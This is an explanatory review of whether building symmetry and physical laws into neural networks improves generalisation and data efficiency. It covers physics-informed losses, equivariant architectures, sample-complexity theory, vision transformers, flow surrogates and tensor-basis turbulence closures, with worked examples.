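# Building known physical and mathematical structure into neural networks: does it improve generalisation, data efficiency and reliability?

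## What it means to build knowledge into a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or the positions of some atoms, into an output, such as a label or an energy. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Designers often know something in advance about the function a network has to learn. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and water that enters a river basin must either stay there or leave. A designer can let the network learn such facts from examples, or build them into its structure so that they hold from the start. Researchers in fluid mechanics, chemistry, hydrology and climate science have tried building them in, hoping for networks that need fewer examples, make smaller errors and give sensible results in conditions absent from their training data. Others expect that a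 network with enough data and computing power will learn the same facts from examples, and that building them in wastes effort or even does harm.

### Training, test error and architecture

Training begins with arbitrary weights. A computer runs the network on examples with known answers and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A low loss on the training examples does not show that the network will do well on new ones, because a network with enough weights can memorise the training examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. A network generalises well if its average error on this set, called the test error, is low.

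Data efficiency means how few training examples a model needs to reach a given error. Test error often falls roughly as a power of the number of examples N, with error ≈ c·N^(−α), where α is called the scaling exponent. Halving the error takes four times the data when α = 0.5 and sixteen times when α = 0.25. Built-in knowledge can lower c, which cuts the data needed to reach any given error by a constant factor, or it can raise α, which gives an advantage that grows with the amount of data.

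A network's architecture is the fixed form of its computation, including how many layers it has, which numbers feed into which, and which weights several parts share. Even before training, it limits which functions the network can represent. Many of the remaining functions will fit the training examples equally well. An inductive bias is anything in the learning method that makes it more likely to select some of these functions than others. The architecture, the loss and the training procedure are all sources of inductive bias.

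### Data, loss and architecture as places for knowledge

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, located prior knowledge at four points of the learning process: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, and a check on the finished model. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, drew nearly the same map and recommended the architecture to designers who want the knowledge to enter "in a hard way". The other entry points, on their account, admit it softly. Leaving aside the check on the finished model, that gives three places that shape what a network learns.

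Changing the training data takes the least redesign. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a designer can add a mirrored copy of every photograph with the same label. This technique, called data augmentation, lets the network learn a symmetry from transformed copies of training examples. It works with any architecture, but it lengthens training, and the network may learn the symmetry imperfectly, as it may anything else it learns from data.

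The best-known way of putting knowledge into the loss is the physics-informed neural network, which Raissi and colleagues popularised in 2019 for problems governed by differential equations, that is, equations relating a quantity to its own rates of change. Take a cup of coffee whose temperature above that of the room, u, falls at a rate proportional to u itself, so that du/dt = −k·u. A network receives the time t and returns an estimate û(t). In the formulation of *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026), the loss is a sum of three terms:

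L = L_data + L_equation + L_boundary

For the coffee, L_data is the mean squared gap between û and the measured temperatures. L_equation is the mean square of dû/dt + k·û over a sample of times; this expression is zero wherever the network obeys the law of cooling. L_boundary is the squared gap between û(0) and the known starting temperature. L_equation can be computed without temperature measurements at the sampled times, so the law can substitute for missing measurements.

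This is a soft constraint, meaning that training encourages the property but does not guarantee it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, list common problems: the terms of the loss can push the weights in opposite directions, and a network can reach a low average loss while still breaking the boundary conditions in particular spots. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds that nothing enforces the physics after training, so small errors can compound over a long prediction into a physically impossible state. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than standard numerical methods at solving a known equation, and prone to miss a reasonable solution even on toy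 problems. It has had some success at inferring unknown quantities in an equation from data.

A designer can also build knowledge into the architecture. Suppose the coffee network's output is û(t) = u₀ + t·N(t), where u₀ is the known starting temperature and N is the trainable part. At t = 0 the second term vanishes, so the output equals u₀ whatever the weights, both before and after training. This is a hard constraint, a property that the architecture enforces for every setting of the weights. A model is unconstrained with respect to a property if its architecture does not enforce that property, though the model may still learn it. The coffee network has a hard constraint on its starting temperature but is unconstrained with respect to its rate of cooling.

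### Invariance and equivariance

Much of the knowledge that designers build into architectures concerns symmetry. For example, two small balls on a level table are joined by a spring with a natural length of 1 and a stiffness of 3. One ball is at the origin and the other at (2, 0), so the spring is stretched by 1. It stores an energy of ½·3·1² = 1.5 and pulls the second ball towards the first with a force of (−3, 0). Rotating the whole arrangement a quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the second ball to (0, 2). The energy is still 1.5, but the force becomes (0, −3), which is the old force rotated by the same quarter-turn.

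Rotating the input positions x by a rotation R leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the force by R. A function f is called invariant if f(Rx) = f(x), as the energy is, and equivariant if f(Rx) = R·f(x), as the force is.

An architecture can enforce both. The network can first compute the distance d between the balls and pass only d to its trainable part. Rotation doesn't change d, so it can't change the estimated energy. For the force, the network can multiply a trainable function of d by an arrow of length 1 that points from one ball to the other, so that the output turns with the arrangement. A model that works from the raw coordinates has no such guarantee. The simplest one would estimate the energy as w₁x + w₂y, where x and y locate the second ball. If every training example lies along the horizontal axis, y is always zero and the data don't constrain w₂. The estimate for the rotated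 arrangement is 2w₂, which could be anything. Adding rotated copies to the training set would fix this, but the model would then have more examples to train on.

A correct constraint rules out only wrong functions, so statistical theory predicts that the model will need less data. A false constraint causes errors that more data cannot correct. If the table is tilted, for example, the energy also depends on orientation, because one ball may sit higher than the other, and a model that takes only d as input cannot represent this dependence.

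### Five architectural routes

*Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (Myne, Leahy and Soklaski, 2022) is a review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does national security research for the US government. It covers many published attempts to combine knowledge with deep learning. Its part on architecture describes five ways to do this, ranging from small changes at the input to a redesign of the whole network.

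1. Input layers that embed invariances. The network works from quantities that a transformation leaves unchanged, like the distance d above. The examples include a model of turbulent flow and an image network that exploits quarter-turns.
2. Inputs chosen by a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes, which stand for things or concepts, and edges, which stand for relations between them ("man wears shirt"). A program reasons through the graph to find which inputs matter for the case at hand, and fills the places of the others with zeros.
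3. Constrained intermediate variables. Somewhere between input and output the network has to compute a quantity with a physical meaning, which a known equation ties to the rest.
4. Graph neural networks. Such a network represents objects as nodes and relations as edges, and updates each node from its neighbours with shared functions. Since every node uses the same functions, one network can handle five objects or fifty.
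5. Networks that learn the parameters of differential equations. The known equation does part of the computation and a trained network supplies the parts nobody knows. The result is a hybrid model.

For architecture alone, Myne and colleagues collected accuracy gains of 0.6 to 16%, and reductions of 6 to 70% in test error and 40 to 57% in training data. They also found one model that performed similarly with a third of the parameters, and another that trained 440 times faster.

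These ranges are a poor guide to the benefit a designer can expect, because nearly every figure comes from a paper written to promote the method that produced it, and methods that make results worse are seldom published. Myne and colleagues note that researchers report gains more often than disadvantages, that the model chosen for comparison is sometimes questionable or missing, and that hardly anyone reports cases in which built-in knowledge degraded performance. Most of the improvements they found were reported without a number. The numbers that do exist use different measures of error on different problems, so averaging them would be meaningless. The ranges are also incomplete. For architecture, the same review's table of individual results lists error reductions of 3.3% and 99%, and one entry that reads "same".

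A related literature suggests how large such a bias can be. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of standard numerical methods. Of these, 76 reported beating the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some had timed a highly accurate solver against a much less accurate network, although the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others had chosen a slow solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, the solver outperformed the network in seven. The articles with fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. Because these articles compared networks with classical solvers, the 79% figure does not carry over to comparisons between constrained and unconstrained networks, though the incentives that produced it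 probably do.

### New samples, shifted conditions and extrapolation

A claim that a network "generalises" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose the training set for the spring problem contains springs between 1 and 3 units long, most of them short and most lying roughly east to west. A test on more springs from the same source only measures performance on new samples of the same kind. A test on springs that are mostly long, or that mostly run north to south, involves shifted conditions, of which the training set contains few examples. A test on a spring stretched to a length of 6 requires extrapolation, because nothing in the training set came near that length. Shifted conditions and extrapolation are both out-of-distribution, meaning that the test inputs differ systematically from the training data.

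Built-in structure helps in some of these directions but not others. If the architecture is rotation invariant, a spring that runs north to south is no longer unusual, because the trainable part receives only its length. This invariance doesn't help with the spring of length 6. For that, the network would need different knowledge, such as the form of the spring law, and the law would still have to hold at that length. Dai and colleagues observe that conditions in practice shift in a few recurring ways: in the physical parameters, the geometry of the problem, the resolution of the data and the length of the forecast. Methods that interpolate well can fail without warning under any of these shifts.

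An ordinary test set may not reveal such a failure. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a family of general-purpose image models, compares two small networks that have the same architecture but were trained differently. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the first scored 87.3% and the second 86.6%. On artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, the first scored 45.0% and the second 73.7%. Because the architecture was the same, this gap came from the training alone.

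### The bitter lesson and the vision transformer

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the classic case against building in knowledge, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He argued that researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But because computation keeps getting cheaper, he wrote, general methods catch up over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Sutton thought designers should not build in knowledge of things like space, objects and symmetries, but only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Game-playing programs fitted this pattern. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned in 2016 from human games and the rules of Go. By 2020 its successor MuZero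 had mastered several games with neither, though it needed a great deal of computation and separate training for each game.

Image recognition soon provided a test of the idea. The dominant design was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. Each layer therefore processes local neighbourhoods, and when an object moves in the image, the response moves with it, a property called translation equivariance. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of this structure. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. In every layer, each patch can use information from every other patch, and before training the network has no information about which patches are neighbours.

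When trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. With pretraining, which means training on a large general collection before adapting the network to its task, they approached and then overtook the convolutional networks as the collection grew from 14 million to 300 million images. On subsets of the largest collection, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computational cost with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The transformers needed between a quarter and half as much computation to reach the same accuracy. They also learned the layout of an image from the data, as their internal codes for nearby patches resembled each other after training.

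Later work has confirmed that large-scale training makes up for the missing structure, but has also found that the structure is not a handicap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernised convolutional design that equalled or beat transformers of similar size after pretraining on a large collection of images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and reached 90.4% on ImageNet. The best transformers trained with comparable or more computation had scored between 90.2% and 90.45%. They pointed out that many earlier comparisons had set new transformers against an old convolutional design. They took their result as support for Sutton, because data and computation had mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures.

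As of late 2026, whether convolutional networks or transformers work better depends on the task. *DINOv3* trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters as its largest model, but also trained small convolutional networks to imitate it, for devices that run convolutions efficiently. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained both designs on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional model was better at outlining and locating structures in a scan. The transformer was better at classifying scans, retrieving similar ones and drafting reports, although its lead over the best rival classifiers was within the margin of error. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, re-examined a reported convolutional advantage in telling cell types apart under the microscope.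 The advantage nearly disappeared when both designs were pretrained, with the best convolutional network scoring 91.35% and the best transformer 91.27%.

It is less clear how much this history implies for physics. Nearby pixels in a photograph usually belong together, whereas energy in a closed system is always conserved, and no larger data set will reveal exceptions. But even when a rule is exact, it may not be clear whether to build it into a network. The protein-structure program AlphaFold 3, for example, leaves out a rotation symmetry that was built into its predecessor.

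### What a fair test needs

Testing whether built-in structure helps means comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one while keeping everything else equal. The first requirement is equal effort, so the unconstrained baseline should be a current design, tuned as carefully as the new model and given the same access to pretraining. In Graemer and Di Caprio's experiments, a small pretrained network reached 90.0%, while a much larger one of the same family, trained from scratch, reached 88.0%. Pretraining only one of the models being compared could therefore change which one scores higher.

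The baseline should also receive the same knowledge through its data. If a model with built-in rotation symmetry is compared with a baseline trained without rotated examples, the experiment tests only whether the knowledge helps. Adding rotated examples to the baseline's training data tests whether it is better to build the symmetry into the model or teach it through data, which is the choice a designer faces.

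A fair comparison also needs to account for computation. A constrained layer may take more computation per step than an ordinary one, and the time saved by a simpler design could go into a larger network or longer training. McGreivy and Hakim require comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the same principle applies to training compute. Repeating the comparison at several training-set sizes also helps, because testing the vision transformer at only 9 million images or only 90 million would have given misleading results in opposite directions.

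To find out what caused an improvement, researchers usually run an ablation, which removes one component of a model to measure what it contributes. Removing the component often makes the network smaller too, so either change could explain a drop in performance. A scrambled-structure control avoids this problem by keeping the component but destroying its content, for instance by randomly reconnecting the edges of a knowledge graph without changing their number. If the scrambled version performs as well as the original, the improvement came from extra capacity or some side effect on training rather than the knowledge itself.

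Last, the test set has to differ from the training set in the way that the claim requires. A random split can be inadequate even when the claim is only about new samples of the same kind. Two cells cut from one microscope image share its lighting and focus, so Graemer and Di Caprio kept all cells from an image on the same side of the split. To test a claim about unfamiliar conditions, the experimenter has to withhold a whole range of conditions, such as every river in a region, every flow around a certain shape or all the warmest years, and let no example from that range influence training or tuning.

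## How much data a correct constraint should save

A correct constraint removes only wrong functions from the set a network can represent. The reduction in test error depends on how much error those functions would have added, and for squared error this reduction can be calculated exactly.

### The symmetric part and the remainder

The transformations that leave the right answer unchanged form a group, which means that undoing one, or applying two in succession, gives another transformation in the set. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that, for such a group, any predictor is the sum of a symmetric part and a remainder. The symmetric part is the predictor's average output over all transformed copies of the input. The remainder averages to zero over those copies.

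Suppose a spring stores an energy of 1.5, and a network's estimate depends slightly on the direction θ in which the spring points: 1.6 + 0.2·cos θ. The symmetric part is 1.6 and the remainder is 0.2·cos θ. The squared error is

(0.1 + 0.2·cos θ)² = 0.01 + 0.04·cos θ + 0.04·cos² θ

If the test springs point in all directions equally often, the middle term averages to zero and the last term averages to 0.02, so the mean squared error is 0.03. The symmetric part alone would have a mean squared error of 0.01.

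Any predictor can be split into a symmetric part and a remainder. When the target is symmetric and the inputs occur equally often in every orientation, the predictor's test error exceeds that of its symmetric part by exactly the mean square of the remainder. An unconstrained network needs examples to learn to make the remainder zero, whereas a hard constraint makes it zero from the start.

Without the condition on the inputs, removing the remainder can increase the error. If every test spring pointed at θ = 120°, where cos θ = −0.5, the remainder would be −0.1 and would cancel the network's other error. Removing the remainder would then raise the squared error from 0 to 0.01.

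### A regression with twenty weights or five

An example from linear regression shows how large the saving can be. Twenty lamps hang at five distances from a light sensor, four at each distance. Their brightnesses are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The sensor's reading is a weighted sum of the brightnesses plus random noise of variance σ², and a regression estimates the weights from n readings. If it treats every lamp separately, it has d = 20 free weights. But lamps at the same distance light the sensor equally, so swapping the brightnesses of two of them doesn't change the weighted sum. A model with this symmetry built in has only five free weights.

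Because of the noise, the regression gets every weight slightly wrong. The expected squared error of one weight is σ²/(n − d − 1), and the errors of all d weights add up. The expected excess error, meaning the test error beyond the unavoidable σ², is therefore

σ²·d / (n − d − 1)

With n = 50, this is (20/29)σ² ≈ 0.69σ² for twenty weights and (5/44)σ² ≈ 0.11σ² for five. The larger model would need 197 readings to match the smaller one with 50.

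In a linear model, the saving depends on how many weights the symmetry removes and has little to do with the size of the symmetry group. The lamps can be rearranged in almost eight million ways, yet this symmetry reduces the data needed by only about a factor of four. In two extreme cases given by Elesedy and Zaidi, making all d inputs interchangeable leaves a single weight, and a mirror symmetry in one input removes a single weight.

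Now suppose that some lamps are dusty, so that lamps at the same distance no longer count equally. The five-weight model can represent only the average weight at each distance. Let b² be the sum of the squared differences between the true weights and these averages. The part of the truth that the model discards does damage twice. It acts as extra noise in the training readings, and it is missing from every prediction. With 50 readings the expected excess error becomes

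(σ² + b²)·5/44 + b²

This error reaches 0.69σ², the error of the unconstrained twenty-weight model, when b² is about 0.52σ². If b² is smaller, the false constraint still gives better predictions. The break-even point falls quickly with more readings, because they reduce the unconstrained model's error but not the final b² term.

| Readings | Excess error, 20 weights | Excess error, 5 weights, constraint true | Largest b² at which the constraint still pays |
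|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.00σ² | 0.26σ² | 3.75σ² |
| 50 | 0.69σ² | 0.11σ² | 0.52σ² |
| 500 | 0.042σ² | 0.010σ² | 0.031σ² |

So a rough approximation that is worth building in when data are scarce can become a liability once they are plentiful.

### Finite and continuous groups

A linear model can represent few functions to begin with. Kernel regression is closer to a neural network, since it can fit any smooth function: it predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples, with a penalty on rough functions. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, showed that its excess error falls in proportion to

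(σ²·V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

Here s measures the target's smoothness, roughly as the number of times one can differentiate it. V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the group can turn into one another. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

A finite group of |G| transformations divides the volume V by |G| and leaves the dimension d unchanged. If the target is invariant under quarter-turns, |G| is 4, so a model with that invariance built in needs a quarter as many examples to reach the same error. The scaling exponent stays the same, so the constraint reduces the data needed by a constant factor.

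A continuous group also lowers d. Rotations in space, for example, have three dimensions, so they can reduce nine input dimensions to six. For s = 6, this raises the exponent from 0.57 to 0.67. Cutting the error a hundredfold would take about 3,200 times as much data without the symmetry and 1,000 times as much with it, and the gap widens as the target error shrinks.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) analyses finite groups at realistic sample sizes and finds that an invariant kernel always has some advantage, but that this advantage approaches the full factor of |G| only as the number of examples grows.

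### Where trained networks depart from the theory

Both theorems assume that the target is exactly symmetric. The kernel result also assumes a roughness penalty tuned to the noise and to the smoothness of the target, which nobody knows in advance. A more basic limitation is that a kernel's measure of similarity is fixed before training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews the limit in which neural networks behave like kernels because their layers are infinitely wide and their weights barely move. Practical networks often operate far from this limit. Their internal representations adapt to the target during training, which can make them much more data-efficient than their initial kernel. An unconstrained network may therefore learn part of a symmetry on its own, in which case the constraint saves less data.

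The theory also assumes that the constrained model can still represent the right function. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, found a small counterexample in which the symmetry is correct but the way it is imposed excludes the target function. The target is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which doesn't change when the inputs are swapped. Their network has two hidden units, each of which turns its input z into z + αz², and symmetric weights that treat both units equally. The two squared terms then have the same sign and can't cancel, so no setting of these weights gives the target. Without the constraint, the same network could give the units opposite weights, cancel the squares and represent the target exactly.

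In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tried to measure the predicted factor of |G| on small trained networks. The task was to classify points in a ring-shaped region by a pattern of n petals, which looks the same after a turn of 1/n of a circle. Each network had 1,185 weights, and n ranged from 1 to 12. Adly counted the examples needed for 80% accuracy and estimated how fast the symmetric network's advantage grew with n. Theory predicts a slope of 1, and the estimate was 1.28. But the more cautious of two uncertainty intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repetition with finer steps in the number of examples gave −0.82, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. A control showed more clearly that not every constraint of that strength helps, because networks that averaged over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle did worse than networks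 with no constraint.

### Symmetric laws, aligned data

Even when a law is exactly symmetric, the data may not be. A chair is still a chair upside down, but nearly every chair in a data set stands upright, so the height of a point above the floor helps to tell a leg from a seat. A rotation-invariant network can't use that information.

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) found that in ordinary linear regression with more examples than weights, a true constraint lowers the expected error even if the data have preferred orientations. With more weights than examples, as is usual for neural networks, the constraint can raise the error. This happens when features that change under rotation correlate strongly with the invariant features that determine the answer, because the constraint discards the extra evidence that the changing features provide.

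They also devised a test for alignment, which trains a small network to distinguish the original examples from randomly rotated copies. Its accuracy would be 50% if the data had no preferred orientation. It reached 94% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, and 98% on QM9, a standard set of 133,000 small molecules. On QM7b, a smaller set of molecules, it reached 90%.

When the examples in a dataset tend to share an orientation, building in rotational symmetry can either help or hurt. On ModelNet40, an unconstrained network classified 78% of objects correctly, while an equivariant one classified 60% correctly. On QM7b, the equivariant network cut the error in a molecule's dipole moment (the direction and strength of its charge imbalance) from 0.100 to 0.041 atomic units, even though the test molecules kept their usual orientation.

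Part of the explanation is whether orientation helps predict the answer. In ModelNet40, a network given only an object's orientation predicted its class better than chance, but in QM7b orientation revealed almost nothing about the dipole. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the same axis, the unconstrained network did better on that dataset too. They suggest that the original molecular result also arose because small groups of neighbouring atoms occur in many orientations, even if whole molecules do not. The alignment test scored only 66% on such fragments of QM9. An equivariant network can reuse what it learns about a fragment wherever the fragment occurs, though this experiment doesn't prove that this reuse causes the gain.

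### Rapidash: one network with different symmetries

Published models usually differ in more than their symmetry, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) built Rapidash, a convolutional network for sets of points in space, to vary the symmetry while keeping the rest of the design fixed. The least constrained version is equivariant only to shifts in position. A second version adds rotation symmetry by using only the distances between points. A third is also rotation-equivariant but stores features for many directions at every point, so it can represent orientation. A variant of the third version adds a reference frame that marks the object's standard orientation and rotates with the object.

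They tested these networks on predicting the dipole strength of QM9 molecules, dividing ShapeNet objects into parts, and predicting human movement from 200 training examples. They also rotated the test data for the last two tasks.

| Version | Dipole error (10⁻³ debye) | Part overlap, aligned / rotated (%) | Motion error, original / rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 22.1 | 85.2 / 31.6 | 5.56 / 52.7 |
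| Rotations, distances only | 17.4 | 79.1 / 79.1 | over 100 / over 100 |
| Rotations, with directions | 10.4 | 84.3 / 84.2 | 5.43 / 5.42 |
| Rotations, directions and reference frame | not tested | 85.4 / 85.4 | 5.73 / 5.73 |

On molecules, rotation symmetry with directions halved the error. On aligned ShapeNet objects, it lowered overlap by about one point, which the reference frame recovered. The shifts-only network, however, failed on rotated objects. The distances-only version had a correct symmetry but too little expressive power. It fell six points behind on the parts task and couldn't predict motion at all, because distances alone don't determine a direction.

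The direction-carrying networks took about ten times as long per pass through the data, but extra computation doesn't seem to explain their lead. Widening the shifts-only network until it was equally slow raised its overlap on aligned objects from 85.3 to 85.4, and longer training didn't close the gap on molecules. No run in the main capacity comparison lasted more than nine hours, so the results might differ for much larger networks. Reference frames had mixed effects on the motion results, although Vadgama and colleagues write that they improved performance consistently. The frame raised the error from 5.43 to 5.73 in the basic network and lowered it from 4.77 to 4.69 in one that also received velocities.

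### Air around cars, blood in arteries

Fluid flow offers a sharper contrast, because the same equations govern data sets with very different alignment. In *Symmetry in the Wild*, Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2026) studied neural surrogates, networks trained to reproduce the output of flow simulations that are slow to run. Their unconstrained model, AB-UPT, was the leading design for car aerodynamics. They built an equivariant counterpart, AB-GATr, with the same number of processing blocks but different layer widths. They also trained AB-UPT on randomly rotated copies of the training data.

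In the car data set, every car faces the same way and the air always arrives from the same direction at 72 km/h. The laws of flow are symmetric only if the car and wind turn together, but the networks received the car's shape without the wind's direction. AB-UPT could learn that direction as a constant, while AB-GATr had to infer it from the shape. The arteries in the three artery data sets are less consistently aligned or not aligned at all, and blood flows along the vessel however the patient lies. The table gives the velocity error relative to the simulation for test shapes in their original orientation.

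| Data set | Unconstrained | Unconstrained, rotated copies | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1.31% | 2.38% | 2.19% |
| Coronary arteries (2,000 synthetic shapes) | 2.02% | 1.37% | 0.98% |
| Brain aneurysms (10,660 synthetic shapes) | 25.5% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Aortic aneurysms (100 patients) | 57.5% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Equivariance made the velocity error two-thirds larger on cars and reduced it by 32 to 57% on arteries. The pressure error of AB-UPT, the unconstrained car model, rose from 5.3% on aligned cars to 16.5% after random rotations of up to 5° and to over 100% after arbitrary rotations. The equivariant model, AB-GATr, stayed at 6.3% throughout. Training AB-UPT on rotations of up to 5° reduced its error under such rotations to 5.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on aligned cars. That would be a better choice than full equivariance for a wind tunnel where cars are slightly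 misaligned.

Rygiel and colleagues take their results on brain aneurysms as evidence that more data don't reliably replace built-in symmetry. The dataset is large for medicine, but its 10,660 shapes derive from only 400 patients' anatomies, so it contains less variety than its size suggests. The researchers also tested only one family of architectures and kept the flow conditions fixed.

### When augmentation can match a hard constraint

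Lawrence and colleagues show that, in linear regression, training on every transformed copy of every example gives the same weights as building in the symmetry. An option that takes less computation to train is to fit an unconstrained model and average its predictions over transformed copies of each test input. Averaging removes the part of the fitted weights that breaks the symmetry, but the symmetric part still contains noise from fitting all twenty weights. In the lamp example, the excess error with averaging is 5σ²/29, or about 0.17σ², compared with 0.11σ² for the constrained model and 0.69σ² for the model with no symmetry.

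Neural networks usually train on a random sample of transformed copies of the data. Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026), in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, proved that the violation of the symmetry then shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Well-chosen rotations do much better than random ones. For example, a remainder of 0.2·cos θ cancels completely between a spring and its half-turned copy. For models built from polynomials, a suitable finite set of transformations makes the symmetry exact, but ordinary neural networks aren't polynomials.

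The average prediction of an infinite ensemble of networks trained with augmentation is exactly equivariant. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) starts from this result and derives conditions under which the same is true of networks with a probability distribution over their weights. A single network trained with augmentation has no such guarantee. It also has to use some of its capacity to handle every orientation, which may be why augmentation did worse than AB-GATr on all three sets of arteries. On cars the two were close, with augmentation slightly ahead on pressure (6.2% error against 6.3%).

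Averaging during both training and testing closes the gap with the symmetric network. In Adly's petal task, networks that averaged their outputs over all n rotations only during training never reached 80% accuracy in cases where the symmetric network did. Networks that also averaged at test time matched it exactly, because the two procedures then perform the same computation. However, each prediction then takes n passes through the network, and for a continuous group no finite number of passes covers all the transformations.

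## Turbulence models: feeding a network quantities that do not depend on orientation

Unlike the surrogates for cars and arteries, which replaced the flow simulation altogether, a turbulence model works within the simulation and supplies one quantity that the equations lack. That quantity must rotate with the coordinate axes, and in 2016 three researchers built this requirement into a neural network's architecture.

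### The closure problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid, but solving them directly for a turbulent flow requires computing every eddy. Engineers usually need only the flow averaged over time, so they split each velocity into an average U and a fluctuation u′ and average the equations. This gives the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026) estimates that solving these instead reduces the computation by ten orders of magnitude for typical engineering systems.

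The averaging introduces an unknown. Suppose the velocity along a pipe alternates between 12 and 8 while the velocity across it alternates between −1 and 1. The averages are 10 and 0, and their product is 0. But the average of the products is (12·(−1) + 8·1)/2 = −2, so the fluctuations carry momentum across the pipe although the average flow in that direction is zero. The averaged equations contain a term of this kind, ⟨u′ᵢu′ⱼ⟩, for every pair of directions. Together these terms form the Reynolds stress, which the averaged equations don't determine. A formula for it in terms of the average flow is called a closure, and finding one is the closure problem.

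The usual closure treats turbulence as extra viscosity, which makes the stress proportional to the rate at which the average flow deforms the fluid. This linear eddy-viscosity model is often very accurate where a flow follows a surface smoothly, but it does badly where the flow separates, as on a wing near stall. In a square duct, it predicts no circulation across the duct, whereas the real flow has two weak vortices in each corner.

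### Five invariants and ten tensors

*Reynolds Averaged Turbulence Modeling using Deep Neural Networks with Embedded Invariance* (Ling, Templeton and Kurzawski, 2016) presents a tensor basis neural network, which predicts the stress at a point from the velocity gradient there. The gradient is a set of nine numbers giving the change of each velocity component in each direction. It splits into a strain rate S, which describes how the fluid deforms, and a rotation rate R, which describes how it spins. Both are 3×3 tensors, meaning tables of numbers that change in a fixed way when the axes turn. Ling and colleagues use the turbulence's time scale to make both dimensionless.

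The output is the anisotropy b, defined by

bᵢⱼ = ⟨u′ᵢu′ⱼ⟩/2k − δᵢⱼ/3

Here k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. If the fluctuations are equally strong in all directions and uncorrelated, b is zero.

Stephen Pope showed in 1975 that any closure of this type that depends only on S and R has to take the form

b = Σₙ g⁽ⁿ⁾(λ₁, …, λ₅)·T⁽ⁿ⁾, with n running from 1 to 10

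The first four of the ten basis tensors are

- T⁽¹⁾ = S
- T⁽²⁾ = SR − RS
- T⁽³⁾ = S² − ⅓I·Tr(S²)
- T⁽⁴⁾ = R² − ⅓I·Tr(R²)

where I is the identity tensor and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The other six are longer products of S and R. The five λ are Tr(S²), Tr(R²), Tr(S³), Tr(R²S) and Tr(R²S²), all of them invariant under rotation.

In the network that implements this formula, eight hidden layers of 30 units each compute the ten coefficients g⁽ⁿ⁾ from the five invariants. A final layer multiplies each basis tensor by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts only the map from invariants to coefficients, so b rotates with the axes whatever the weights are.

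In a hypothetical example, a flow moves in the x direction at a speed of 2y, and the network returns g⁽¹⁾ = −0.1, g⁽²⁾ = −0.05 and zero for the rest. If the axes are turned a quarter-turn clockwise, the same flow moves along the new y axis. The table uses semicolons to separate the rows of each tensor and omits the third direction because its entries are all zero.

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
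|---|---|---|
| S | (0, 1; 1, 0) | (0, −1; −1, 0) |
| R | (0, 1; −1, 0) | (0, 1; −1, 0) |
| Tr(S²) and Tr(R²) | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |
| SR − RS | (−2, 0; 0, 2) | (2, 0; 0, −2) |
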